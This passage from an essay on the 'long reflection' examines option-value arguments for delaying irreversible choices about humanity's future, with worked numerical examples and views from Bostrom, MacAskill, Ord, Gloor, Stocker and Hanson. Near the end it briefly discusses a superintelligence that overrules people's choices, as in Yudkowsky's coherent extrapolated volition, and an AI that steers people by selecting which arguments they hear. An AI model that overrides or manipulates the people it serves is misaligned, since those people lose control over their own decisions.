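The loss from delay hardly matters here. In the earlier calculations, waiting a million years out of a billion lost 0.1 percent of the total value, and in this example waiting would be worthwhile at any loss below a third. The later choosers would also need to be right only slightly more than 60 percent of the time, a little better than today's best guess.

But they must also care about the answer. The table gives the expected value of waiting, assuming that people who don't care would produce nothing of value.

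| How often later choosers would find the true theory | They will certainly care | 80 percent chance that they care | 50 percent chance that they care |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 94.9 | 75.9 | 47.5 |
| 90 percent | 89.9 | 71.9 | 45.0 |
| 75 percent | 74.9 | 59.9 | 37.5 |
| 60 percent | 59.9 | 48.0 | 30.0 |

Committing now is worth 60, so waiting is worse in seven of the twelve cases. With 90 percent reliability, waiting is better only if the chance that later people care is above about two-thirds. That threshold depends on what uncaring people would do. If they were equally likely to choose either theory, the chance would only have to be above 25 percent. If they produced a future as bad as success would be good, it would have to be above 84 percent.

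The example also assumes that people must choose one theory or the other. If a compromise would yield 85 whichever theory was true, they could commit to it today, and waiting would gain them less than 5. Waiting also gains little if one theory has much higher stakes. If acting on B when it is true yielded 1,000, committing to B now would be worth 400 and waiting about 414, because the possibility that B is true would already dominate the decision. This again assumes that people can compare value across theories. The case for waiting is therefore strongest when the leading theories are about equally important and recommend very different things.

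### Surviving, staying uncommitted and choosing well

Bostrom wrote that humanity must prevent any existential catastrophe to keep its ability to steer its future. Existential catastrophes include much more than extinction, so survival is necessary but not sufficient for keeping options open. For example, a civilization whose machines enforce a permanent constitution has survived but can no longer choose a different one. People often leave out this distinction and shorten the argument to the claim that humanity keeps its options open by surviving.

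A civilization can also survive without committing to anything and still be unable to choose its future. Anthony DiGiovanni, quoted in the EA Forum essay *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed*, gives the example of groups that begin to settle space before they have reflected together. The distances between them could later make it very hard to coordinate on any moral priority. The universe could then contain a thousand separate and possibly hostile civilizations without anyone having chosen that outcome or being able to carry out a joint decision to change it.

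The worked example can include all these conditions. Let *k* be the cost of delay and *s* the chance that humanity survives the wait. Let *n* be the chance that nobody makes an irreversible commitment during it, *w* the chance that later people are able and willing to act on what they learn, and *q* the chance that they judge correctly. If every failure is worth nothing, the value of waiting is

100 × (1 − *k*) × *s* × *n* × *w* × *q*.

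If *k* is 0.1 percent and each of the four chances is 90 percent, this comes to 65.5, only slightly better than committing now. If each chance is 85 percent, it comes to about 52, and committing now is better. The chance of survival should reflect only the dangers that waiting adds, because a disaster that would destroy humanity under either policy gives no reason to prefer one.

The four chances also depend on different kinds of work. Stockpiling vaccines improves the chance of survival but won't stop a government from making itself permanent. A temporary ban on claiming territory in space may prevent an early commitment without making anyone wiser. Someone who wants to keep options open therefore has to ask which condition humanity is most likely to fail, since it may not be survival.

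### Surviving in order to decide

MacAskill made a version of the option-value argument in his 2014 doctoral thesis, which treats moral knowledge as information people can pay for. He imagined a foundation leader who could either prevent 1.5 million deaths from malaria or spare a billion chickens from factory farming. She is 99 percent sure that helping chickens has no value, but gives a 1 percent probability to the view that sparing one chicken is worth a tenth as much as saving a human life. Counting a human life saved as 1 unit, the malaria programme has an expected value of 1.5 million and the chicken programme 1 million, so she should choose malaria.

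But if she could learn the truth first, she would have a 1 percent chance of discovering that the chicken programme was worth 100 million, or 98.5 million more than the malaria programme. That information is worth 985,000 lives in expectation, so she should be willing to spend nearly 40 percent of her budget to get it. In practice, research would give her only a better-informed opinion, which is worth less. Learning is still more valuable when the decision is more important, and few decisions are more important than whether humanity should continue.

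MacAskill used extinction to show why the value of moral learning is a reason to keep options open. Extinction cannot be reversed, but if humanity survives, he remarked, "we always have the option of letting ourselves go extinct", or more realistically of greatly reducing our numbers (quoted in Rozendal, 2019, *Uncertainty about the expected moral value of the long-term future*, master's thesis, University of Groningen).

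Even a pessimist could accept this argument. Someone might think there is a 60 percent chance that humanity's future will be worth −100 and a 40 percent chance that it will be worth +100, with extinction at 0. The expected value of survival is then −20. But if later generations can tell which future they face 90 percent of the time, and will stop if it looks bad, the expected value is

0.4 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.6 × 0.1 × 100 = 30.

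The option of stopping adds 50 units, so the pessimist now has reason to hope for survival rather than regret it, even though her odds are the same.

### Where the option is least needed

Lukas Gloor challenged this reasoning in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems*. He calls views "downside-focused" if in practice they recommend mainly making bad things less likely. Upside-focused views put great weight on bringing about very good futures, such as ones with vast numbers of happy beings. Some people had argued that even a 1 to 20 percent credence in upside-focused views was enough to make preventing extinction a top priority, because our descendants could still decide not to settle space, or to settle it very carefully, if they concluded that preventing suffering mattered most.

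In a passage that MichaelA included among the early quotations on the long reflection, Gloor replies that this plan protects people from bad futures only where they need it least. If thoughtful and modest altruists control the future, they will already have averted most of the bad outcomes. Gloor worries about outcomes in which events pass a point of no return and compassionate people never gain control. Survival gives nobody a useful option in those cases.

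The pessimist's calculation left out this connection between who is in control and how the future is likely to go. If careful people are in control, the chance of a bad future might be only 10 percent. Carrying on regardless would be worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80. If these people could also stop, and judged correctly 90 percent of the time, their future would be worth

0.9 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 80.

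The option to stop adds nothing, because the people holding it would end a good future exactly as often as a bad one. Stopping might be very valuable in a future with cruel or careless rulers, but those rulers wouldn't choose it.

Rozendal reached the same conclusion by asking whether a future humanity would be able to change course and whether it would want to. It has a real option only if both are true, and in that case its future is probably good anyway. He allowed for a few exceptions, such as a wise civilization with good reason to expect that things would go badly and no better way to prevent it. *Extinction risk reduction has little option value*, an unsigned document that makes this case, is an extract from his thesis. In its preface, he wrote that he had learned the arguments from people at the EA Foundation and that others had already made them in print.

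*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018) argues that leaving the decision about space to later people has value only if they would decide better than we would. They might have better values, understand more accurately what settling space would be like, be less selfish, or coordinate better. But progress in only one of these respects is not enough. To refrain from settling space for moral reasons, they would need to resist strong economic incentives and prevent any group from setting off on its own.

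One numerical example shows how little keeping options open might help. It assigns even odds to two moral views, one mainly concerned with preventing bad things and another that also values creating good ones. It also assigns even odds to whether good or indifferent people will control the future. The values it uses for settling space are invented.

| | Indifferent people in control | Good people in control |
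|---|---|---|
| View concerned mainly with preventing bad things | −100 | −10, or 0 if they can decide not to settle |
| Balanced view | −5 | 100 |

The four cases are equally likely, so the average value is −3.75 without the option and −1.25 with it. The option removes the loss of 10, but not the loss of 100, because indifferent people would settle space anyway. In a separate model, where the 90 percent confidence interval for the value of the future ran from −0.9 to 0.9, the estimated value of the option was 0.07.

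They accept that the option is worth more to some people than to others. If someone's doubts about the future come mainly from uncertainty about which moral view is right, wiser descendants could resolve that uncertainty and act on the answer. If she mainly fears that her descendants won't be altruistic, leaving the decision to them does not help. But later people may not need to share our values exactly. Suppose we care about only one good thing, and they care equally about that and two others. They might still produce more of it than we could, because they would know much more.

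None of this is an argument for extinction. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude, for other reasons, that reducing extinction risk is good in expectation on most views that judge actions by their results. One reason is that another civilization might settle the same space with values even further from ours. Gloor tells people with downside-focused views not to increase extinction risk, but to try to reduce future suffering in ways that people with other values can accept. *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* also recommends spending some effort on improving the future in case humanity survives.

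### What the objection leaves standing

The objection works against the claim that survival alone keeps humanity's options open. It does much less damage to what Bostrom wrote, because most of the choices he wanted to preserve are not about whether humanity should continue. Brauner and Grosse-Holz state that they are discussing only the option of not settling space, not the general value of keeping options open. A reader on the EA Forum complained that the essay's title would lead people to confuse the two.

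Careful people still have a lot to gain from being able to choose among futures that are all better than extinction. In the example of theories A and B, the civilization never considers stopping, but waiting adds almost 30 units because its descendants know better how to use a future they will have in any case. This gain is greatest in the futures where Gloor expects the option of stopping to matter least, because thoughtful and modest altruists are the people most likely to find the better theory and act on it. Keeping options open mainly helps with making the best use of good futures, which is a separate problem from preventing the worst ones.

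Two premises in Rozendal's reconstruction of Bostrom's argument are that people who are deeply uncertain about their aims gain a lot by preserving their ability to recognize value and steer toward it, and that preventing extinction preserves this ability. Rozendal rejects the first premise, but much of his evidence counts against the second, because a future humanity that is powerful but unwise has not preserved its ability to recognize value. He also acknowledges that Bostrom called preventing catastrophe necessary for a wise and powerful humanity but did not call it sufficient.

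Gloor conceded that option value makes preventing extinction considerably more important, though not overwhelmingly so. Some risk of terrible outcomes would remain even after a long reflection, so careful people would still have something to prevent. They would also know more about the world. From new arguments about infinite populations, for example, they might conclude that failing to prevent existing suffering elsewhere is a bigger danger than causing new suffering. If many people come to favour upside-focused views after reflection, that may also be a sign that the future is better by those views' standards than it now appears. Gloor thought these points were too weak to make preventing extinction a top priority for someone with only a small credence in upside-focused views, but highly relevant for someone with a fairly large one.

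Survival and the quality of later decisions are also harder to separate in practice than in the formula. Gloor guessed that a large catastrophe from biotechnology or nuclear war would have an 80 to 93 percent chance of only delaying the settlement of space, because the survivors would rebuild. Preventing such a catastrophe would then mostly affect which civilization eventually makes the big decisions. He thought the rebuilt civilization would probably do worse, though he was not very confident. Rozendal also expects global catastrophes that fall short of extinction to make the long-term future worse. If they are right, preventing nuclear war may do more to improve the judgement and values of the people who make those decisions than to ensure that such people exist.

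### Whose options remain open

Keeping humanity's options open differs from keeping one's own options open. One commenter on the EA Forum essay argued that even a thoughtful, human-controlled future could be terrible, because many people have values he found horrifying. They might, for instance, accept enormous suffering for the sake of enormous happiness, or endorse harsh retribution. He compared this to machines that want to fill the universe with paperclips and hold a long reflection on whether to make them green or blue, which would not reassure anyone who wanted something other than paperclips. Another commenter added that open options can have negative value, since they include the option of losing control.

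The comparison is a fair warning, but its force depends on how far reflection can change people. The machines in the example consider the colour of the paperclips, and perhaps making staples instead, but never whether office supplies are worth making. People have sometimes abandoned moral beliefs that once seemed fundamental to them. Someone who thinks her present values could be badly mistaken has a reason to let others help decide, because they may correct her errors. If she were certain of her values, she would trust later people only as far as she expected them to agree with her.

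Rozendal doubts that people can wait for moral uncertainty to disappear, particularly about how to compare populations of different sizes. Philosophers have proved that no theory of such comparisons can satisfy certain sets of attractive principles, and every known theory has implications that many of them find unacceptable. He does not expect them to agree soon, and he points out that doing nothing in the meantime is also a choice, which some theories condemn. His argument is a good reason not to expect certainty. But in the example, waiting is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a correct choice from 60 to 61 percent, and people could learn that much without ending the disagreement.

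### Waiting for as long as people learn

Only one of Bostrom's three pieces of advice, to keep options open, gives a direct reason to settle values later. Maxipok favours waiting when an early choice might be catastrophic. The argument from astronomical waste shows that delay loses little value compared with extinction, but it doesn't show that anyone gains by thinking during the delay. That gain comes from option value. If people can learn what is valuable before they make an irreversible choice, and will act on what they learn, they should expect a better result from choosing later, even when no available choice would be a disaster.

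The same reasoning can be used to work out how long to wait. Suppose people start with a 60 percent chance of choosing correctly, can never exceed 95 percent, and close half of the remaining gap to 95 percent every 700 years. If waiting adds only the natural risk of extinction, which Ord estimates at 0.01 percent a century, they should choose after about 6,000 years. If it adds a risk of 1 percent a century, they should choose after about 1,400 years. At Ord's estimate of the total risk today, 1 in 6 per century, they should choose at once unless they can first make themselves safer.

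In this model, people should wait tens of thousands of years, as in the definition of the long reflection, only if they learn slowly and are very safe. If they needed 7,000 years to close half the gap and faced only the natural risk, they should wait about 36,000 years. Both figures assume that judgement keeps improving and that the people who choose later still care about the answer. If people stopped learning after a century, or if each generation became a little less willing to change its plans, they should choose much earlier.

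## How these ideas entered the long reflection proposal

MacAskill developed the idea of the long reflection from moral uncertainty and the value of waiting to learn, which he had already discussed in his 2014 thesis. He is known to have used only one of Bostrom's ideas, the argument about astronomical waste, which helped him judge how long humanity could wait. Two earlier writers had also proposed leaving questions of value to someone wiser, but there is little evidence that he borrowed from either.

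### From moral uncertainty to a long pause

In the January 2018 interview published by Wiblin and Harris, MacAskill argued that, because we are uncertain which moral theory is right, even people who want to do as much good as possible should be very careful about violating rights. He said they should also give great weight to the distant future, even if they doubt the theories that make it so important. And they should try hard to learn more about morality, because they are probably making serious mistakes without knowing it. Aristotle was brilliant and thought deeply about ethics, yet he defended slavery because he believed some people could not live well without it. MacAskill expects later generations to be as appalled by something we take for granted as we are by Aristotle's defence of slavery.

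The long reflection follows from the need to learn more about ethics. If we are probably making grave moral errors, we should do more research in ethics and keep our options open until we know better. Extinction would end that research, so moral uncertainty provides "one additional argument" for ensuring that humanity survives the next few centuries. Moral uncertainty is also a reason to aim for a society that can find out what is valuable before acting on it.

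Wiblin, the interviewer, asked whether humanity should therefore grow and then turn over entire planets to academic philosophy. MacAskill admitted the conclusion might sound self-serving coming from a moral philosopher. But he thought anyone who rejects it must deny one of its premises, such as that we should take moral uncertainty very seriously or that moral philosophy can make some progress. Critics of option value point out that one can also deny that later people would act on what they learned.

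MacAskill's second argument was more political. People who disagree about the best future might still all agree to investigate the question together before anyone commits humanity to an answer, which would let them coordinate now without first settling their differences. This would appeal most to groups that expect to lose an open contest or think they might be wrong, and much less to a group that is certain of its values and strong enough to impose them.

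### A few minutes of a career

MacAskill imagined perhaps 10 billion people debating what is valuable for 10,000 years. He said this would be "absolutely nothing" because humanity or its successors may last for billions of years. He compared this period to the time a person should spend thinking before choosing a career. Wiblin suggested at least a few minutes, or at least 0.1 percent of the whole time.

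If humanity has a billion years ahead of it, spending 10,000 of them on reflection is like spending 48 minutes of an 80,000-hour career (forty years at 2,000 hours a year). If it has ten billion years, the figure is about five minutes. In the September interview with the Future of Life Institute, MacAskill suggested a reflection of perhaps a million years. Out of a billion, that is Wiblin's 0.1 percent, or 80 hours of the career, and few people would call two weeks of full-time thought excessive for a choice they could never change.

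The comparison with career planning conveys the proportions well, but people who plan a career expect to have it themselves. Unless lifespans become much longer, hundreds of generations would live and die during the long reflection without seeing its results. The comparison also leaves out the danger of taking so long, since even a small yearly risk of extinction adds up over 10,000 years. MacAskill's condition that humanity must first reduce this risk to almost nothing addresses that danger, but those generations would still be working for other people's benefit.

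Lucas Perry, who hosted the September interview, raised astronomical waste by asking whether it should affect how long humanity waits. MacAskill answered that it was "definitely informing my view". In January, he had already argued that 10,000 years is a negligible delay, without mentioning astronomical waste in that exchange. The reading list published with the January interview includes Evan Williams's paper *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, but none of Bostrom's three papers on existential risk. MacAskill's answer to Perry is good evidence that Bostrom's argument influenced his view of how long the reflection could last, but neither interview shows that it gave him the idea of a long reflection.

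MacAskill also used the argument more cautiously than Bostrom, who had assumed total utilitarianism. MacAskill said only that it is "at least plausible" that value adds up across lives. In the same interview, he put the chance that nothing is right or wrong at about 50%. He thought people could ignore that possibility when deciding what to do, because if it were true, no choice would be a mistake. He suggested that trying to find out whether anything matters could give people a purpose in the meantime.

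MacAskill's reasons for reflection also go beyond maxipok. He thought the best possible universe might be astronomically better than other extremely good ones, and that small moral disagreements could determine which one people create. For example, one utilitarian may want to maximize pleasure and another to satisfy people's preferences. They mostly agree about what to do today, because improving people's experiences usually satisfies their preferences too, but with nearly unlimited technology they might build completely different worlds. Under maxipok, both worlds would count the same if neither was a catastrophe, but MacAskill wanted humanity to find out which was better.

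### Ord's three phases

In *The Precipice*, Ord proposed a strategy for humanity in three phases: reaching existential security, the long reflection and achieving our potential. *What is existential security*, a post on the EA Forum, quotes his definition of security as a condition in which existential risk "is low and stays low". Ord did not think the risk had to reach zero, because if it keeps falling, the total risk over humanity's whole future can stay small.

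MacAskill had also used the phrase "existential security" for the stage before reflection, in September 2018. The post's writer searched for the phrase in February 2020 and found almost no other relevant uses. MacAskill and Ord had co-founded a charity and were writing a book on moral uncertainty together, so they may well have developed the idea in conversation. The published sources do not establish who thought of it first.

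Ord's reflection is less of a standstill than the January interview suggests. In passages that MichaelA quotes, Ord guesses that it should last for centuries or more, but says that life and progress in most areas would continue. His model is the Renaissance, when intellectual projects in many fields went on for several centuries. People could take important steps before finishing the reflection, as long as they were "sufficiently confident in the broad shape" of their aims before each potentially irreversible one. A decision about settling other galaxies could wait longer still, since the journey would take millions of years.

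The interviewer Arden Koehler asked Ord whether the long reflection might look like ordinary politics. Ord agreed that political discourse is currently very poor and said that people would have to try hard to do better. He wanted a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years, not one determined by who had the most power when the arguing stopped. That aim is useful, but the participants could not check whether they had achieved it.

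### Leaving the question to a machine

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004), a researcher at the Singularity Institute, proposed a way to avoid building one generation's moral mistakes into a superintelligent machine. He began with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him. Fred's "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is what he would choose if he knew the relevant facts and, in harder cases, had also thought for longer and become more like the person he wishes to be.

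The machine would estimate what everybody would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and had grown up further together, and it would act where those wishes agreed. Where humanity's future depended on decisions people had not yet made, the machine should "leave options open, waiting for our decision". Yudkowsky also thought it should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. In his example, our distant descendants may place a huge value on cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. This would not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it might justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecake.

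Yudkowsky had several concerns that MacAskill later shared. He thought that some normal modern practice might one day horrify people as slavery does now, and he criticized plans to give machines a few fixed moral principles, because nobody had asked what would happen if the principles were wrong. He meant his own method only as a starting point for finding out what arrangement people would want, and they might want to replace the method itself. He warned against starting points that include "one-way steps". A machine that simply granted each individual's wishes would be such a starting point, since people might later be unable to change the rules for how their wishes interact.

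He also looked for a procedure his enemies could accept. He imagined terrorists writing a superintelligence who sincerely want to avoid ruining the future. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew doing the same job. They can't tell him to follow the Qur'an, because he would ignore them. But they could advise him not to trust his present opinions and to include the whole world in the process, and he could give them the same advice. MacAskill's political argument has a similar structure, since he wanted a goal that people with opposed values could share.

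The main difference is that Yudkowsky's plan uses a machine to predict where moral growth would lead, so that people need not spend centuries growing, while MacAskill's has people debate the moral questions themselves. Yudkowsky did want humankind to remain "ultimately in charge of its own destiny", and he expected people's direct votes to count for more as they became wiser. Until then, though, the machine could overrule a choice that people would predictably regret.

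When Perry asked MacAskill about coherent extrapolated volition, MacAskill said "I don't really know that much about it" and that it had always seemed under-defined. He understood it as a way to add up people's idealized preferences, which he distinguished from finding out what is right. He noted that a few hundred years ago, asking what "society" wanted would have meant asking what white men wanted. For the deeper question, he said the key thing was to "punt it", or leave it until people could think about it properly. He may have absorbed some of Yudkowsky's ideas indirectly, but his answer is evidence against direct borrowing, so the two proposals are best described as parallels.

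### Philosophy that can wait

In the last chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom recommended leaving some questions to better thinkers. *Superintelligence 29*, the reading group's notes on the chapter, explains that he thought of a discovery as making information available earlier than it would otherwise have been. If somebody proves a theorem in 2014 instead of 2040, the world has it for 26 extra years. For many questions in mathematics and philosophy, those years make little difference, and later people or machines will probably be better at answering them. Bostrom therefore thought researchers should work on problems with a deadline, such as making AI safe. According to one of the group's readers, he quoted a colleague's remark that a Fields Medal, a prize in mathematics, shows that the winner could have done something important and didn't.

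Bostrom was advising researchers on how to spend their time. He did not propose postponing space settlement until philosophical questions were answered. But whether a philosophical question can wait depends on when people will need the answer. A member of the reading group objected that the hardest problems in the book are about what we mean by "value", and that science should slow down until philosophy catches up. If people are about to make an irreversible decision that depends on what is valuable, they have a deadline for answering that question, which the long reflection would remove by postponing the decision.

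Bostrom also recommended projects that look good in many scenarios and on many moral views, which is similar to MacAskill's test for what humanity may safely commit to. MacAskill may well have known the chapter, since both men worked at Oxford. But he did not mention the book in his January account of the long reflection or in the September interview, so the textual evidence shows only another parallel between their ideas.

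### What MacAskill and Ord added

Bostrom's 2013 call for continued deliberation left open who should deliberate and what should wait until they finished. MacAskill described a project for the whole of humanity. A forum user asked how anyone could get 10 billion people to work on philosophy when many are not interested in it. MichaelA replied that Ord did not mean this literally, that MacAskill probably didn't either, and that most people might contribute indirectly by keeping the economy running. A shared project still has an advantage over a panel of experts, because people are more likely to respect a decision they helped make.

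MacAskill also hoped that people with enough time and information would converge on the same moral view. If they didn't, he would become more sceptical that a correct one exists. But agreement is good evidence for a view only if people reach it independently. Ten billion people in a single conversation would share teachers and books, and their children might grow up with one dominant doctrine and never hear a serious defence of another. Several societies that rarely exchanged ideas would be a better test, though it would be harder to stop all of them from acting early.

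If people never converge, MacAskill would accept a compromise. For instance, one part of civilization could pursue art and ordinary human flourishing while another produced pure bliss. He also considered dividing the universe equally among 10 billion people, with perhaps a thousand galaxies each, and letting them trade. By Ord's estimate of the number of galaxies within reach, each person would get only about two. MacAskill thought such a division would lead to a pretty good outcome, but he worried that many of the owners might miss the correct moral view, if there is one.

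In the meantime, humanity would not settle the stars. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay that also argues for careful planning before settlement, supports this with a thought experiment. If past societies had been able to settle space without reflecting first, some would have taken slavery with them. Later reformers could abolish it on Earth, but they might never reach settlers who had left centuries earlier at close to the speed of light.

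MacAskill also wanted people to make the final judgements. AI systems could do moral philosophy, present arguments and perhaps create new morally informative experiences. People would then decide what to believe, although they might gradually hand over more of the decisions during a very long transition. He thought it would be "quite a reckless thing to do" to order obedient machines to work out what is right and then do it. However, people who keep the final decision may still have little control, because a machine that chooses which arguments they hear could lead them to almost any conclusion.

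MacAskill thought it very unlikely that billions of people in many countries would coordinate carefully enough to follow this plan, though he cited the eradication of smallpox as a sign that large-scale cooperation is possible.

### Irreversible decisions on the way to safety

Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, argues that humanity can't become safe without first making some of the choices it is supposed to postpone. Ending the danger of nuclear war might require a world government or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, but whether to create either is the sort of question the reflection should answer. MacAskill also imagines that the people who reflect may have enhanced their own intelligence. Stocker objects that whether to alter human nature is another main question for the reflection, and that people may not be able to undo the change if they later decide against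 it.

Stocker thinks the pause would also be unstable. It would require some 500 generations to make sacrifices for people further from them in time than we are from the builders of the pyramids. Any group that expected to gain by settling the galaxy first would be tempted to break the agreement, and the more likely others seemed to break it, the less anyone would gain by waiting. Stocker infers that everybody would then know the reflection had no chance of being completed. That inference is too strong, because people often keep agreements when they expect others to keep them and gain little by cheating. But the first settlers might gain territory that nobody could take from them. Preventing early settlement would probably require enforcement, and Stocker expects the enforcers to be authoritarian.

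He considers whether computers could make the reflection so short that these problems disappear. By one estimate, all human thought in history amounts to about 10³⁶ operations, which a planet-sized computer like the one in *Astronomical Waste* could repeat in about a millionth of a second. Stocker replies that people would still have to get through the years before the computer existed. He also doubts that more computation alone would improve philosophy. Philosophers write under the pressures of their own time, and philosophers in the long reflection might defend whatever had made their society possible, just as Aristotle defended slavery. If their society had created and destroyed trillions of conscious machines along the way, they might be reluctant to conclude that this was an atrocity.

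The economist Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, makes a related objection about ordinary social change. In excerpts collected in *Robin Hanson on the long reflection*, he observes that many small local choices add up, within a few decades, to changes that people could reverse only with enormous difficulty. He argues that stopping such changes for centuries would take far more intrusive control than preventing nuclear wars or pandemics. People would also get used to a static world of discussion and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could block every proposal, and the reflection might never end.

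Commenters disagreed about how much change the reflection would have to prevent. One thought that people could make many changes that were very hard to reverse, as long as they kept seeking the truth and prohibited changes that were irreversible even in principle. Another replied that almost nothing except extinction is irreversible if one ignores how hard it would be to reverse. A rule that prohibits only what nobody could ever undo may permit a dictatorship that would take a thousand years to overthrow, but prohibiting everything that is hard to undo leads to Hanson's frozen world. Ord's approach avoids both extremes by requiring confidence before the boldest steps, though someone would still have to decide which steps those are.

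The best reply to Stocker and Hanson comes from MacAskill's January interview. He accepted that people would have to commit to some things beforehand, and proposed that these should be "extremely good for basically whatever moral view" turns out to be correct. His examples were higher intelligence, better knowledge of the world, more empathy, more time and more cooperation. People who disagree about the best future can all see the use of these, so committing to them need not favour any one answer. A treaty to reduce nuclear arsenals could also meet this standard, but a world government with permanent powers probably could not, because many people value national independence or fear tyranny.

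This narrows the objection considerably, but it works better for goals than for methods. MacAskill said that higher intelligence is strictly good if everything else stays equal, but in practice other things may change too. A treatment that makes people cleverer might also make them less patient or less attached to their families, and people would disagree about whether the trade-off was worthwhile. Nearly everybody wants to avoid nuclear war, but people disagree about how much freedom to give up to prevent it.

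An irreversible decision can still be worth making. Suppose humanity has a 5 in 6 chance of surviving the century, as Ord's estimate of the total risk implies, and a world authority would raise this to 99 percent. Suppose also that the authority might permanently impose bad values, and that this would be as bad as extinction. If humanity would be equally safe after this century either way, the authority would improve humanity's prospects as long as its chance of imposing bad values was below about 16 percent. Stocker is right that becoming safe may rule out some good futures, but a society that refuses every such risk may not survive long enough to reflect.

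Ord noticed the same tension. Security requires a commitment to avoid existential catastrophe, which is itself a form of lock-in, but this small lock-in can prevent much larger ones. He suggested making the commitment very difficult to overturn rather than permanent, just as many constitutions require a large majority for any amendment. He would even allow for the remote possibility that later people will have good reason to choose extinction, as long as they could not cause it by accident.

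The EA Forum entry *Long reflection* goes further, saying that reducing risk conflicts with keeping moral options open so often that it may not make sense to treat them as separate, successive stages. Ord partly allowed for this. He thought that some ethical questions might be too urgent to leave until humanity was safe, and that people should explore them while working on security. One such question would be how much power to give a world authority, because people would have to answer it before they could begin the reflection.
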